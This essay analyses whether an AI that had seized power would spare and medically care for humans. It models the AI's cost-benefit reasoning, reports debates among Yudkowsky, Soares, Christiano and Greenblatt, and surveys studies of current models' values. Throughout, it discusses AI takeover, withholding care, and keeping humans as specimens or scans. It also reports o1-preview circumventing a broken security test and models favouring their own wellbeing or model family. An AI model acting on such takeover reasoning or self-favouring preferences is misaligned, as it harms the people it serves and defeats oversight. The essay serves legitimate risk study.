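Humans could also bargain by threatening to resist. One of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that a rational AI would weigh the downsides of killing people, including their resistance and the distrust of other AIs, and might find that peaceful trade was better. That may be a reason to spare humans, especially early on. It is a much weaker reason to cure them, because after a complete takeover an AI can withhold medicine without fighting anyone.

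### The decision rule

Suppose that the AI has resources R and that care would cost C, including any delay. Let V(x) be the value it gets from its other goals when it has x to spend on them, and let H be the value it places on humans receiving care. It pays when

H > V(R) − V(R − C).

The right side is the value the AI forgoes. This value depends on how much the AI gains from its last few resources, so the shape of V matters as much as the size of C.

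**Zero concern.** If H is zero, the AI refuses to pay, as Yudkowsky concludes.

**Value proportional to resources.** An AI that wanted as many computers as possible might value every computer equally. Then V(x) = vx, where v is the value of one unit of resources, and the rule becomes

H > vC.

R drops out, so this AI would make the same decision about a given cost whether it owned one star or every reachable galaxy. Greater wealth makes the cost a smaller share of what the AI owns, but that share doesn't affect its decision.

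**Logarithmic value.** Now suppose that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, so that going from one galaxy to two is worth as much as going from a billion to two billion. Then V(x) = k ln x, where k sets the scale. For small costs the AI forgoes about k × C/R, so it pays when

C/R < H/k.

The largest fraction of its resources it would give up is now fixed, however rich it becomes. If it values human care a billionth as much as doubling its resources, it will give up as much as 0.7 billionths of whatever it has. That human care is "nearly free" is therefore a good argument for this AI, even though it's still a maximizer and would like to own everything.

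An AI like this would also be cautious. It would be indifferent between keeping what it had and tossing a coin to double or halve it. The philosopher Will MacAskill, interviewed by Wiblin, recommends training superintelligent AIs to be very risk averse so that humans can coexist with them. If such training produced an AI that valued cosmic resources logarithmically, the AI would also lose little, by its own values, from giving up a small share of them.

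For some goals, extra resources eventually add almost no value. An example is V(x) = M(1 − e^(−x/S)), where x is the AI's resources, M is the most value it could ever get, and S is roughly the amount of resources it needs to get most of M. If the AI owns 100 times S and gives humans 1% of that, it loses about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of M. Almost any positive concern for humans would outweigh that loss.

Perhaps few AIs would be so easily satisfied. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares people's need for oxygen, which they stop thinking about once they have enough, with their wish for wealth or a better world. Someone with both kinds of desire can always use more resources, and so could an AI if even one of its goals could never be fully met. Even an AI that only wanted a particular car to be red might use whole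 galaxies' worth of resources to become more certain of the car's color, or to defend it against aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

This is a good argument that such an AI would take everything nobody gave it a reason to leave. It's less convincing as an argument that the reason must be strong, because an AI can want all the resources in the universe while valuing the last of them very little. Suppose that 99 of an AI's hundred goals are fully satisfied, and each extra unit of resources adds only a tiny value ε by serving the last one. The AI provides care when H > εC, meaning that it values the care more than what it could otherwise do with the resources. If the last goal is to become slightly more certain that a car is red, ε may be so small that a faint concern for humans could outweigh it.

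Mixed goals can also work against humans. Suppose an AI values resources mostly logarithmically, with a small part of its value proportional to them. Suppose also that when it holds today's world power supply, the proportional part contributes a millionth of what it gains from one more watt. If its resources then grow 10³³-fold, the logarithmic gain from each extra watt shrinks 10³³-fold while the proportional gain stays the same, so the proportional gain is now 10²⁷ times the logarithmic one. At human scale, this AI would appear to judge a gain by the percentage it adds to its resources, and almost no test at that scale could reveal how it would behave with galaxies.

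### Agents that are content with enough

A maximizer looks for the best option, while a satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold. A satisficer that needed only one star to reach its threshold could give humans another star and still reach it. Even a very slight preference for healthy humans might then be enough to make it do so, because it would have no reason not to.

Yudkowsky doubts that a satisficer would stay one, since it could reach its threshold by building an ambitious successor. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares it to a person who hates work and creates a much harder-working mind to do it for them. A lazy AI might also not mind curing its own laziness if that took little effort.

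Yudkowsky's example of the tenacity that training rewards is OpenAI's o1-preview model. In a 2024 security test, evaluators told the model to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault in the test setup had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start the program with a command that printed the text. Yudkowsky compares this to a chess program such as Stockfish, which defends every pawn without any passion for pawns. He thinks a program that played as well but let some pawns go would have to be more complicated.

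Developers could try to penalize an AI for doing more than a task required. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same online companion, predicts that this penalty would be only a "surface patch" that would fail as the AI grew smarter and modified itself. The main reason it gives is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than "push a little, but not too hard, and don't build anything that pushes harder". This judgment about which designs are simple is based on past research, and nobody has tested it on a superintelligence.

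A satisficer with no preference between acceptable options might or might not create a maximizer. A satisficer with a slight preference for healthy humans has a reason to avoid creating a successor that would neglect them, and could choose a successor that shares its preference. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest against a satisficer with no concern for humans.

Some writers think an AI could realistically have modest wants. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants with hunger. Evolution made people care a lot about food, but food is now fairly cheap to provide, and getting hungry three times a day doesn't stop anyone from being a good person. The comparison works if all of the AI's unintended goals resemble hunger, but satisfying those goals would make little difference if it also had one that resembled ambition.

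### A billionth of the universe is still a galaxy

Yudkowsky's example concerns an AI that doesn't care about humans. It is harder to say what an AI would do if it cared slightly, and readers argued about this in 2025 in the comments on Redwood Research's essay on deaths from a takeover. Greenblatt had estimated about an 85% chance that an AI would have some small motivation to keep humans alive, and only about a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough.

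A reader replied that Greenblatt had this backwards, and that caring slightly about humans wouldn't lead an AI to give them a slight share of its resources. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars that the AI could use for something it liked better. The reader compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05. The shopper doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches. A craving for variety might occasionally lead them to buy an apple, but perhaps not if apples were only their tenth-favorite fruit. The reader concluded that, by default, small motivations achieve nothing unless the AI has some extra feature that makes them affect what it does.

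The fruit example leaves out prices. An apple worth a hundredth as much as a peach is still the better buy if it sells for less than a hundredth of the peach's price. Whether helping humans is worthwhile likewise depends on how much the AI gives up to do it. Shelters that delay the AI by a month would lose it nearly two billion stars. Running hospitals around one star, after the probes have left, would take very little by comparison. The objection is therefore much stronger against sparing humans during the AI's early growth than against caring for them later.

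Greenblatt answered that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. By slight caring, he meant caring enough to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources. He would call what the reader had described a slight preference, and he agreed that the vastness of the galaxies could outweigh it. He then distinguished relative concern from absolute concern. With relative concern, you would spend a billionth of your resources on something even after learning that you were extremely rich. With absolute concern, you would give up a fixed amount of other value for it, so the fraction you spend falls as you get richer.

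Consider two AIs, one with relative concern for humans and one with absolute concern. Each owns the Sun's output and would give up a billionth of it for humans, which is 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts, or about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth. If both then learn that they will own every reachable galaxy, the AI with relative concern would give up 4 × 10³⁷ watts, as much as all the starlight of the Milky Way, while the AI with absolute concern would still give up 3.8 × 10¹⁷. Either amount would easily cover the 10¹⁴ watts that ten billion people need for rich-country living with advanced medicine, but only the AI with relative concern would accept a month's delay.

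It's easy to switch between the two ways of counting without noticing. Another reader estimated that the best possible computers could perform 10³⁵ operations per second per kilogram of matter. If a comfortable human life takes eight tonnes of matter, each second of that life uses matter that could have performed about 10³⁹ operations, which the reader put at three billion years of work by all of today's computers. The reader argued from this that no such AI would keep people in physical form. But eight tonnes each for ten billion people is only about 10⁻³⁷ of the usable matter in the reachable universe. Both figures describe the same loss, and an AI would find it large or negligible depending on which kind of concern it had.

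The first reader thought relative concern described some humans well, along with minds that work like a parliament, where a faction with a billionth of the votes might get a billionth of the budget. But the reader thought it was a poor fit for a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Another reader called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share people's insensitivity to scale, because the same flaw would damage many of its other abilities.

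That second criticism goes too far. A maximizer with logarithmic value would gain little from a billionth of the universe even though it knows exactly how many stars that contains. Whether training would produce such values is an open question, and Greenblatt claimed only that it was plausible. He pointed out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. That may be true, but nobody has ever faced that choice. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people who seem to have no ambitions, arguing that we can't infer that someone wouldn't want to do a thing if they have never had the chance.

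A third reader suggested two more ways in which an AI might care about humans and still not spend resources on them. It might care equally about a vast number of other things, so that each one's share was too small to justify the delay. Or it might reserve no shares and put each block of resources to its best use, which would always be something slightly better than humans. This reader saw no reason to think a reserved share was more likely than either alternative. Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic, and now gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. At the rate L, a ten-billionth corresponds to a delay of six months.

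The first reader also thought that slight caring could disappear over a long plan. Suppose an AI sometimes picks its less preferred option, and does so more often the closer the two are in value. A single decision then has some chance of preserving Earth, but if preserving it takes many steps, the AI could change its mind at any of them. With a 10% chance of staying on course at each of ten steps, it would have a one in ten billion chance of completing the plan. Caring for survivors would be especially vulnerable to this, because it takes centuries of decisions. But an AI that wavered like this would also struggle to settle a galaxy, so the model probably doesn't describe a superintelligence that can.

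### What absolute concern would buy

Absolute concern is easiest to measure in Suns, where one Sun is the Sun's full output for as long as it shines. The table covers AIs that value resources in proportion to their amount, have no rivals and have already kept people alive. It assumes, as before, that the AI's power supply would double every year and that people die at today's rate until care begins. The third column gives the earliest date when the delay caused by full care would lose the AI no more than it was willing to give up.

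| Most the AI would give up for care | Longest delay it would accept | Years until full care is affordable | Deaths before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Sun | 1.5 milliseconds | 37 | 2.3 billion |
| 1,000 Suns | 1.5 seconds | 27 | 1.7 billion |
| 1 million Suns | 25 minutes | 17 | 1.1 billion |
| 1 billion Suns | 17 days | 7 | 450 million |

An AI in the first row would refuse to start care in year 9, because the delay would lose it about 300 million stars. It would readily provide care once it had a Dyson swarm. An AI with a relative concern of a trillionth would be willing to give up about 100 million Suns, and could provide full care within that limit after ten or eleven years.

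A maximizer wouldn't start as soon as helping became worthwhile, though. Waiting another year would halve the delay and lose only about 0.6% of the people it could have helped. If its concern was proportional to the number of people it helped, it would keep waiting for about six years, until the shorter delay from another year no longer outweighed the deaths. Around 370 million more people would die in the meantime, so a maximizer that cares about people could still treat them worse than a doctor would. The same calculation applies to an AI with logarithmic value.

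Concern for humans that is fixed in absolute terms can also be too small to provide anything useful. Suppose training left an AI willing to give up 1% of today's world power supply for humans, permanently, but no more than that even after it had acquired a galaxy. That is 2 × 10¹¹ watts, or 20 watts for each of ten billion people, which is a fifth of what a human body burns and so too little even to feed them.

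Between these extremes is a range in which an AI would provide care for living humans but wouldn't accept the losses needed to keep them alive in the first place. A month's delay for shelters loses nearly two billion Suns, while running care takes 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ of one, so the range covers almost 22 powers of ten. In this range, people would have to survive the AI's early growth for some other reason, perhaps because it began building in space or because someone else gave it something in return for protecting them. Even a faint concern for the survivors' welfare could then lead it to give them advanced medicine.

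If an AI had accepted a month's delay because it valued people's welfare, it would be even more likely to care for them afterward, since ongoing care would take nearly 10²² times less than it had already given up by waiting. But it might have spared them for a reason unrelated to their health. A reader on Redwood Research's site described an AI that loses 1 point of value for each human it kills, gains 10 from whatever humans would do with a star, and gains 1,000 from using the star itself. This AI wouldn't kill eight billion people to gain a few stars, but it wouldn't give them a star either.

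With those numbers, the AI would consider killing everyone as bad as losing eight million stars. If each star is worth as much as the Sun, it would accept a delay of just over three hours to avoid killing everyone. To accept a month, it would have to mind each death more than 200 times as much. The reader chose the numbers only for illustration, but they show how much the AI would have to care about human deaths to accept even a short delay.

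Whether this AI would provide medicine depends on what it counts as killing. If it counts only the deaths it causes, it can let everyone grow old and die without lowering its score. If it counts every death equally, saving a life is worth a thousandth of a star to it. Keeping someone alive for 1,400 years at 10,000 watts takes far less than that, about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ of a star's lifetime output, so it would provide the medicine.

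An AI might instead want healthy humans to exist somewhere in the universe, without caring which ones. It could then let all the survivors die, avoid the early delay entirely, and raise new people from stored cells once it had settled its galaxies. Greenblatt accepts that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up would have no reason to favor the humans who already existed.

If a maximizer places no value on human welfare, letting people live doesn't make it any more likely to look after them. It wouldn't use even one watt for their comfort unless their health served some other purpose. An AI that kept humans as specimens, for example, would treat the illnesses that spoiled its results, but it would have little reason to stop them aging as long as enough children were born to replace the dead.

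## What might make an AI care, and what that concern would buy

Anyone who expects the survivors to live well needs a reason to think the AI would care about them somewhat, or would make a deal with someone who did. Christiano starts from how people spend money. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he argues that most societies would spend far more than that on any of many minor goals, such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting famous gods whom people are fairly sure don't exist.

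Shelters might delay an AI by a month, which would lose it about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe. The same fraction of humanity's combined income is $1,700 a year. Christiano thinks humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources ($100 million a year) to protect the interests of any weaker creatures that happen to exist.

### Kindness and its critics

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean helping weaker creatures get what they want when it takes little effort. Humans are the only very intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they have some kindness, though evolution had no goal of producing it. Humans want many different things, and the more varied an agent's wants are, the more likely it is that one of them is kind. A tiny amount of kindness also uses so few of an agent's resources that selection would barely act against it. Training might even encourage it, since developers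 reward models for treating people well and the models learn by imitating human writing. Christiano could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that an AI cares a little to 50%, but not to 10%.

One objection is that humans single out kindness as a trait an AI might share because they happen to be kind themselves, much as a species that loved art might expect its AI to love art. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether it will be kind, whatever its own traits. That answers the charge of bias, but one example of an evolved mind is still weak evidence about trained ones. Christiano himself finds one argument against expecting kindness compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so kindness would eventually disappear if it were often a serious handicap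 in training.

Soares doubts that humans are kind in the required sense of helping creatures get what they already want. He might pay $5 to satisfy the wishes of every fish, but not if the money could instead help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He thinks an AI might well care about something "kinda like humans", and that it would then build an improved imitation of them. Christiano answers that ordinary people change their approach when the person they're trying to help hates it. The exchange made Soares think it somewhat more likely that an AI with random goals would keep humans and warp them, though he committed only to a chance of at least one in a thousand.

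Oliver Habryka, who joined the same discussion, expects an AI to lose its kindness toward existing people as it thinks harder about what it values. He compares this to the way people stopped caring about sky gods once the idea no longer described anything real. The example can also support Christiano, who includes gods in his list of minor causes, because people may still look after a temple after they stop believing in its god.

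Competition could also eliminate an AI's slight concern for humans. A commenter argued that AIs will build other AIs, and that those best at seizing resources will have the most successors. Greenblatt replied that an AI can put its own power first for as long as necessary and act on its concern later. He made an exception for a race so fierce that an AI that gives humans only a millionth or a billionth of its concern couldn't spare the resources to save anyone. Even without such a race, delayed help would come too late for people who needed a shelter at the start.

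### Someone else's money

In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimated about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. In the comments, he put the chance that kindness alone would provide one at roughly 50% and called trade the more important source. If the two are independent, trade must have about a 70% chance of providing a motivation for the total to reach 85%. Replacing the 50% with his later, lower figure of 35% reduces the total only to about 80%, so his estimate depends mostly on trade.

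In such a trade, someone who values humans rewards the AI for looking after them. The buyer might be an alien civilization that the AI meets in space, or someone it never meets. The second case is called acausal trade, where each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Christiano gives the example of humans who keep control of their own AIs and run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won. If these humans reward the simulated AIs that behave kindly, a real AI that can't tell whether it is in a simulation has a reason to be kind too. The buyer must offer at least as much as the AI gives up by caring for humans. After the AI has built a Dyson swarm, full care uses 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output, so a buyer with one spare star could offer nearly four trillion times the minimum. For shelters during the AI's early growth, the minimum is far higher, at nearly two billion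 Suns.

Soares doesn't rule out sales to aliens, but he thinks people rely on them too heavily. He asks why a buyer would choose humans over the countless other things it could want, such as giant gold obelisks. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI will store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later, which would require only their brain scans. A reader of Greenblatt's essay pointed out that a buyer who pays extra for living people probably also wants them to have a decent standard of living. Trade that keeps people physically alive would therefore probably include care, but people sold as scans would get medicine, or some digital equivalent, only if the buyer provided it.

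Another reader of the essay put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. This reader gave 1% to concern that the AI picks up in training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of history who had kept control, and 5% to 10% to all dealings with aliens. The first figure is low because developers who could make an AI value humans for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover. Without that ability, they would be more likely to produce an AI that wants something like crude simulated humans who praise its work all day. The reader thought dealings with aliens would help only if the aliens minded losing humans in particular, so that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for the loss.

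These percentages strongly affect the life-expectancy estimate based on Bostrom's figures. If nobody survived unless the AI cared, and the chance of its caring were 10% to 15%, survivors would need a 17% to 26% chance of getting advanced medicine for the estimate to break even. If half of all people survived, they would need only a 3% chance.

Greenblatt also gives about a 30% chance that an AI would be willing to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping humans alive. A thousandth of the reachable universe is 20 million galaxies, and an AI willing to lose that much could wait five million years before expanding. For such an AI, the difference in resources between bare shelters and excellent hospitals is far too small to matter. If the 30% estimate is roughly right, it is a better reason to expect care than any argument about billionths of the AI's resources, provided the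 AI also cares how people live.

### Concern of the right kind

Even if an AI's concern were strong enough to provide humans with medicine and abundance, it might be directed at something else. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI has to care about people in exactly the right way. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't 95% of the way to giving humans a good future, and having some humanlike values isn't the same as having all of them at a low weight.

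If an AI did pick up a wish for "free people getting what they want" as one preference among billions, its other preferences would probably distort that wish, according to the companion. Humans who want to preserve nature might still change the parts where larvae eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise change them to suit its other preferences.

The wish is also ambiguous. An AI could grant everyone's wishes without safeguards, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It could separate people so they couldn't hurt each other and give each person a limited number of wishes, which most would use to ruin their own lives or minds. It might build a small habitable world and satisfy every desire there, including the desire for revenge. It might govern forever by the values of the 2020s. Or it might decide that all animals count about equally and build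 a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous.

The companion presents these as illustrations and predicts that reality would be stranger. They give good reason to doubt that slight concern would produce a wonderful future, but medicine is a more modest goal, and several of these grim worlds would have it. Someone with cancer who was granted wishes would wish for a cure. The small world that satisfies every desire would have excellent hospitals, and an AI with the values of the 2020s would at least treat disease, though it might be unwilling to halt aging. Only the nematode paradise would clearly have no medicine for humans. The 1,400 years might not be worth living in some of the other worlds, but Bostrom's simple model doesn't account for this because it counts every year as equally good.

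Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound much rarer than it is. Someone who tries to respect another creature's wishes usually leaves it some say in its own affairs, and he doesn't think that requires a perfect theory of what the creature would want after long reflection. Soares worries about creatures that accept each step of a process but end up with an outcome they would have refused at the start. Life extension seems especially prone to this. A patient might reasonably accept a repaired heart, then a better memory, then a calmer temperament, and after a thousand years have little in common with the person who first asked for help. Soares also asks what an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would do, and whether it would let the baby grow up.

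An AI that respects what people want has a direct reason to provide medicine, since most people want to be well, and it can leave alone those who refuse treatment. An AI that wants the human species to continue has much less reason. Conservationists can save a species while most individual animals die of disease. An AI could likewise keep a few thousand people to preserve the species, or to study them as specimens, and let them age. It could do this without disliking people, and it could truthfully say it wanted humans to continue.

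### Cheaper ways for humans to continue

If an AI wants only that humans continue in some form, it can choose the form that takes the fewest resources. The table ranks the options for ten billion people by how much a patient AI would lose through delay. The figure for uploading is Greenblatt's rough estimate of a trillionth, and the assumed delays are a month for shelters and a year for leaving Earth intact. Uploads run on 20 watts each. Full care adds a month for research and between five days and eight weeks for treatment, depending on how early it starts.

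| What the AI provides | Power used or given up, in watts | Share of the reachable universe lost to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scans | Almost none | 10⁻¹² |
| Running uploads | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹² |
| Shelters with decent living | 5 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Shelters with full care | 10¹⁴ | 4 to 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Intact Earth without care | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Intact Earth with full care | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

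The figure of 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, roughly agrees with Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. The paper's assumptions about computers built around a star imply about 38 watts per simulated mind if the star is like the Sun.

The most surprising comparison is between the fourth and fifth rows. If leaving Earth intact really takes a year, an AI that spared the oceans and forests but let everyone die of old age would lose at least three times as much as one that moved people into shelters and treated them for everything. Medicine comes last only because it has to be added to some way of keeping people alive.

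Greenblatt wrote that keeping people physically alive would take at most about a thousand times as many resources as uploading them, and perhaps only as many. A reader found this implausible because the AI could store scans without ever running them, while living people need food for generation after generation. Greenblatt answered that nearly all the loss comes from the early delay, whether for shelters or for scanning. The reader agreed that this was the main question.

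The table supports Greenblatt. Sheltering people loses about 17 times as much through delay as scanning them, and the power for food is negligible by comparison. An AI could save more time by freezing people's brains and scanning them later. If cooling a whole body takes a billion joules and the brain is 2% of body weight, cooling ten billion brains would take 2 × 10¹⁷ joules, or less than three hours of the world's present power use. Even a month's delay, about 260 times as long, would be within Greenblatt's limit.

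The reader also thought an AI might pause the uploads and run them only if it met someone who valued biological minds, which could easily never happen. Greenblatt agreed that this would amount to death, but he expected an AI with any motive at all to run some of the uploads, because doing so takes so few resources.

For people who accept uploading, it is also the form of care that needs the least power. An upload doesn't age or catch infections, and it can have any virtual house it wants, all for a five-hundredth of the power that full care gives a physical person. The AI in the earlier example would give humans only 1% of today's power supply. That wouldn't be enough to feed ten billion people, but it could run all of them as uploads.

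That gives an AI with a small budget a strong incentive to steer people toward uploading. It could offer them a choice between an ordinary life that ends in death and a digital one with a thousand times the standard of living. The same reader expected most people to choose the digital life on reflection, but doubted that this would count as real consent. Another commenter thought many religious people would find uploading more frightening than dying.

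### How current models weigh human lives

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have measured what today's language models choose. The best-known attempt is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair in both orders and many times over, because the answers varied. They then gave each event x an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ² chosen to fit the answers, so that the chance of a model preferring x to y is

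Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the gap between the two values into a probability using the bell curve. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a loop, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

To compare amounts of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

to each good, where N is the quantity, and looked for quantities with equal value. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

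The shape of the curve could matter as much as the ten-to-one ratio. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in survivors adds the same value. Going from one person to ten billion takes ten tenfold increases, and the first three reach a thousand. An AI that valued survivors this way would get 30% of the added value from keeping a thousand people alive, and 60% from keeping a million alive. It might give a small town advanced medicine and let everyone else die. An AI could therefore care about human life and still find saving most people barely worth the delay, though nobody has shown that the curve holds for such large numbers.

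The exchange rates also depend on how the question is worded. A reader who rephrased it found much weaker preferences between nationalities in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With the new wording, more than 99.9% of GPT-4o mini's answers favored saving lives over receiving $30. Mazeika has said that letting models reason before they answer brings the rates much closer to one. A superintelligence would presumably reason before deciding what to do with ten billion people, so the ten-to-one figure is a poor guide to its choice.

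In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim of coherent values more strictly. They took 100 of the original statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model with consistent values should pick a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. Across 16 model setups, the choices followed this rule through all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases on average.

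That is far from perfect, but seven different rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so the models clearly have some consistent tendencies. They were most consistent about life and species, averaging 89% with reasoning turned on. Larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with or without reasoning.

The results of the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, show a weakness in the test. A model also passes if it picks a statement equally often no matter how desirable the statement becomes, and Ajayi and colleagues report that Opus's curves were notably flat. A statistical check found a reliable trend in only 58% of its cases with reasoning on, compared with 77% for the average model. Some of its consistency may be indifference to amount, which would be a serious defect in an AI choosing between a shelter for a thousand people and hospitals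 for ten billion.

A model's stated preferences may also have no effect on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured the preferences of seven models and could predict 94.4% of their remaining choices between pairs, but found a gap between those preferences and the models' behavior. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), which used trade-offs specific to AI, found that coherent preferences were rare. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) avoided part of the problem by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, including longer and shorter versions of the same task. All 20 had similar preferences, such as for explaining concepts. This is better evidence of what models will put effort into, but it concerns their work, not human welfare.

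Some of the most worrying evidence comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, which shares several authors with the 2025 study. Gioino (2026) reports that it covered 56 models. In one experiment, the researchers trained an AI to write the text a given model would most prefer. For Qwen 2.5 72B, it wrote a series of pleasant images, including sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived settings, models chose this kind of text over saving a human life.

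The choice was hypothetical, but it fits Soares's fish example. A model may choose saving a life over nearly everything on an ordinary list and still rank it below something found by a deliberate search. A superintelligence deciding how to use a galaxy could search much further.

An AI's concern can also depend on whether its instructions mention moral behavior. In a driving benchmark, nine models made 7,201 decisions. The share of animals they ran over ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini, though all nine avoided rocks. They ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that they were partly protecting property. When the instructions no longer mentioned moral behavior, the models almost always ran over the animals. After a takeover, humans would own nothing and have no say in the AI's instructions.

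The size of the concern in such tests is less of a problem. A model that gives up anything noticeable for a weaker creature shows concern far above a trillionth, and if a superintelligence kept even a small fraction of that concern relative to its other goals, it could provide hospitals. But an AI that takes over is more likely to be one whose values had gone wrong, so the models that do best in these tests may be the least informative about the AI that ends up in charge.

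Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, came closest to measuring how much an AI would give up to help others, although the beneficiaries were other AIs. They put five models in seven realistic work settings. In one, a model had filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs, and a newcomer could make no progress unless the model gave up some of its places. In another, a model managed a second AI that was receiving abusive comments on its code. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most concern overall, and it helped more when it had to give up less, as the decision rule predicts for an agent with some concern. The researchers caution that they measured only apparent concern, since a model might share for other reasons.

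Opus was more generous with comfort than with practical help, which is what survivors would need. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro also treated AIs from their own model families better than other AIs. If a superintelligence kept that preference, it might spend the resources it set aside for weaker minds on older AIs before it built hospitals for humans.
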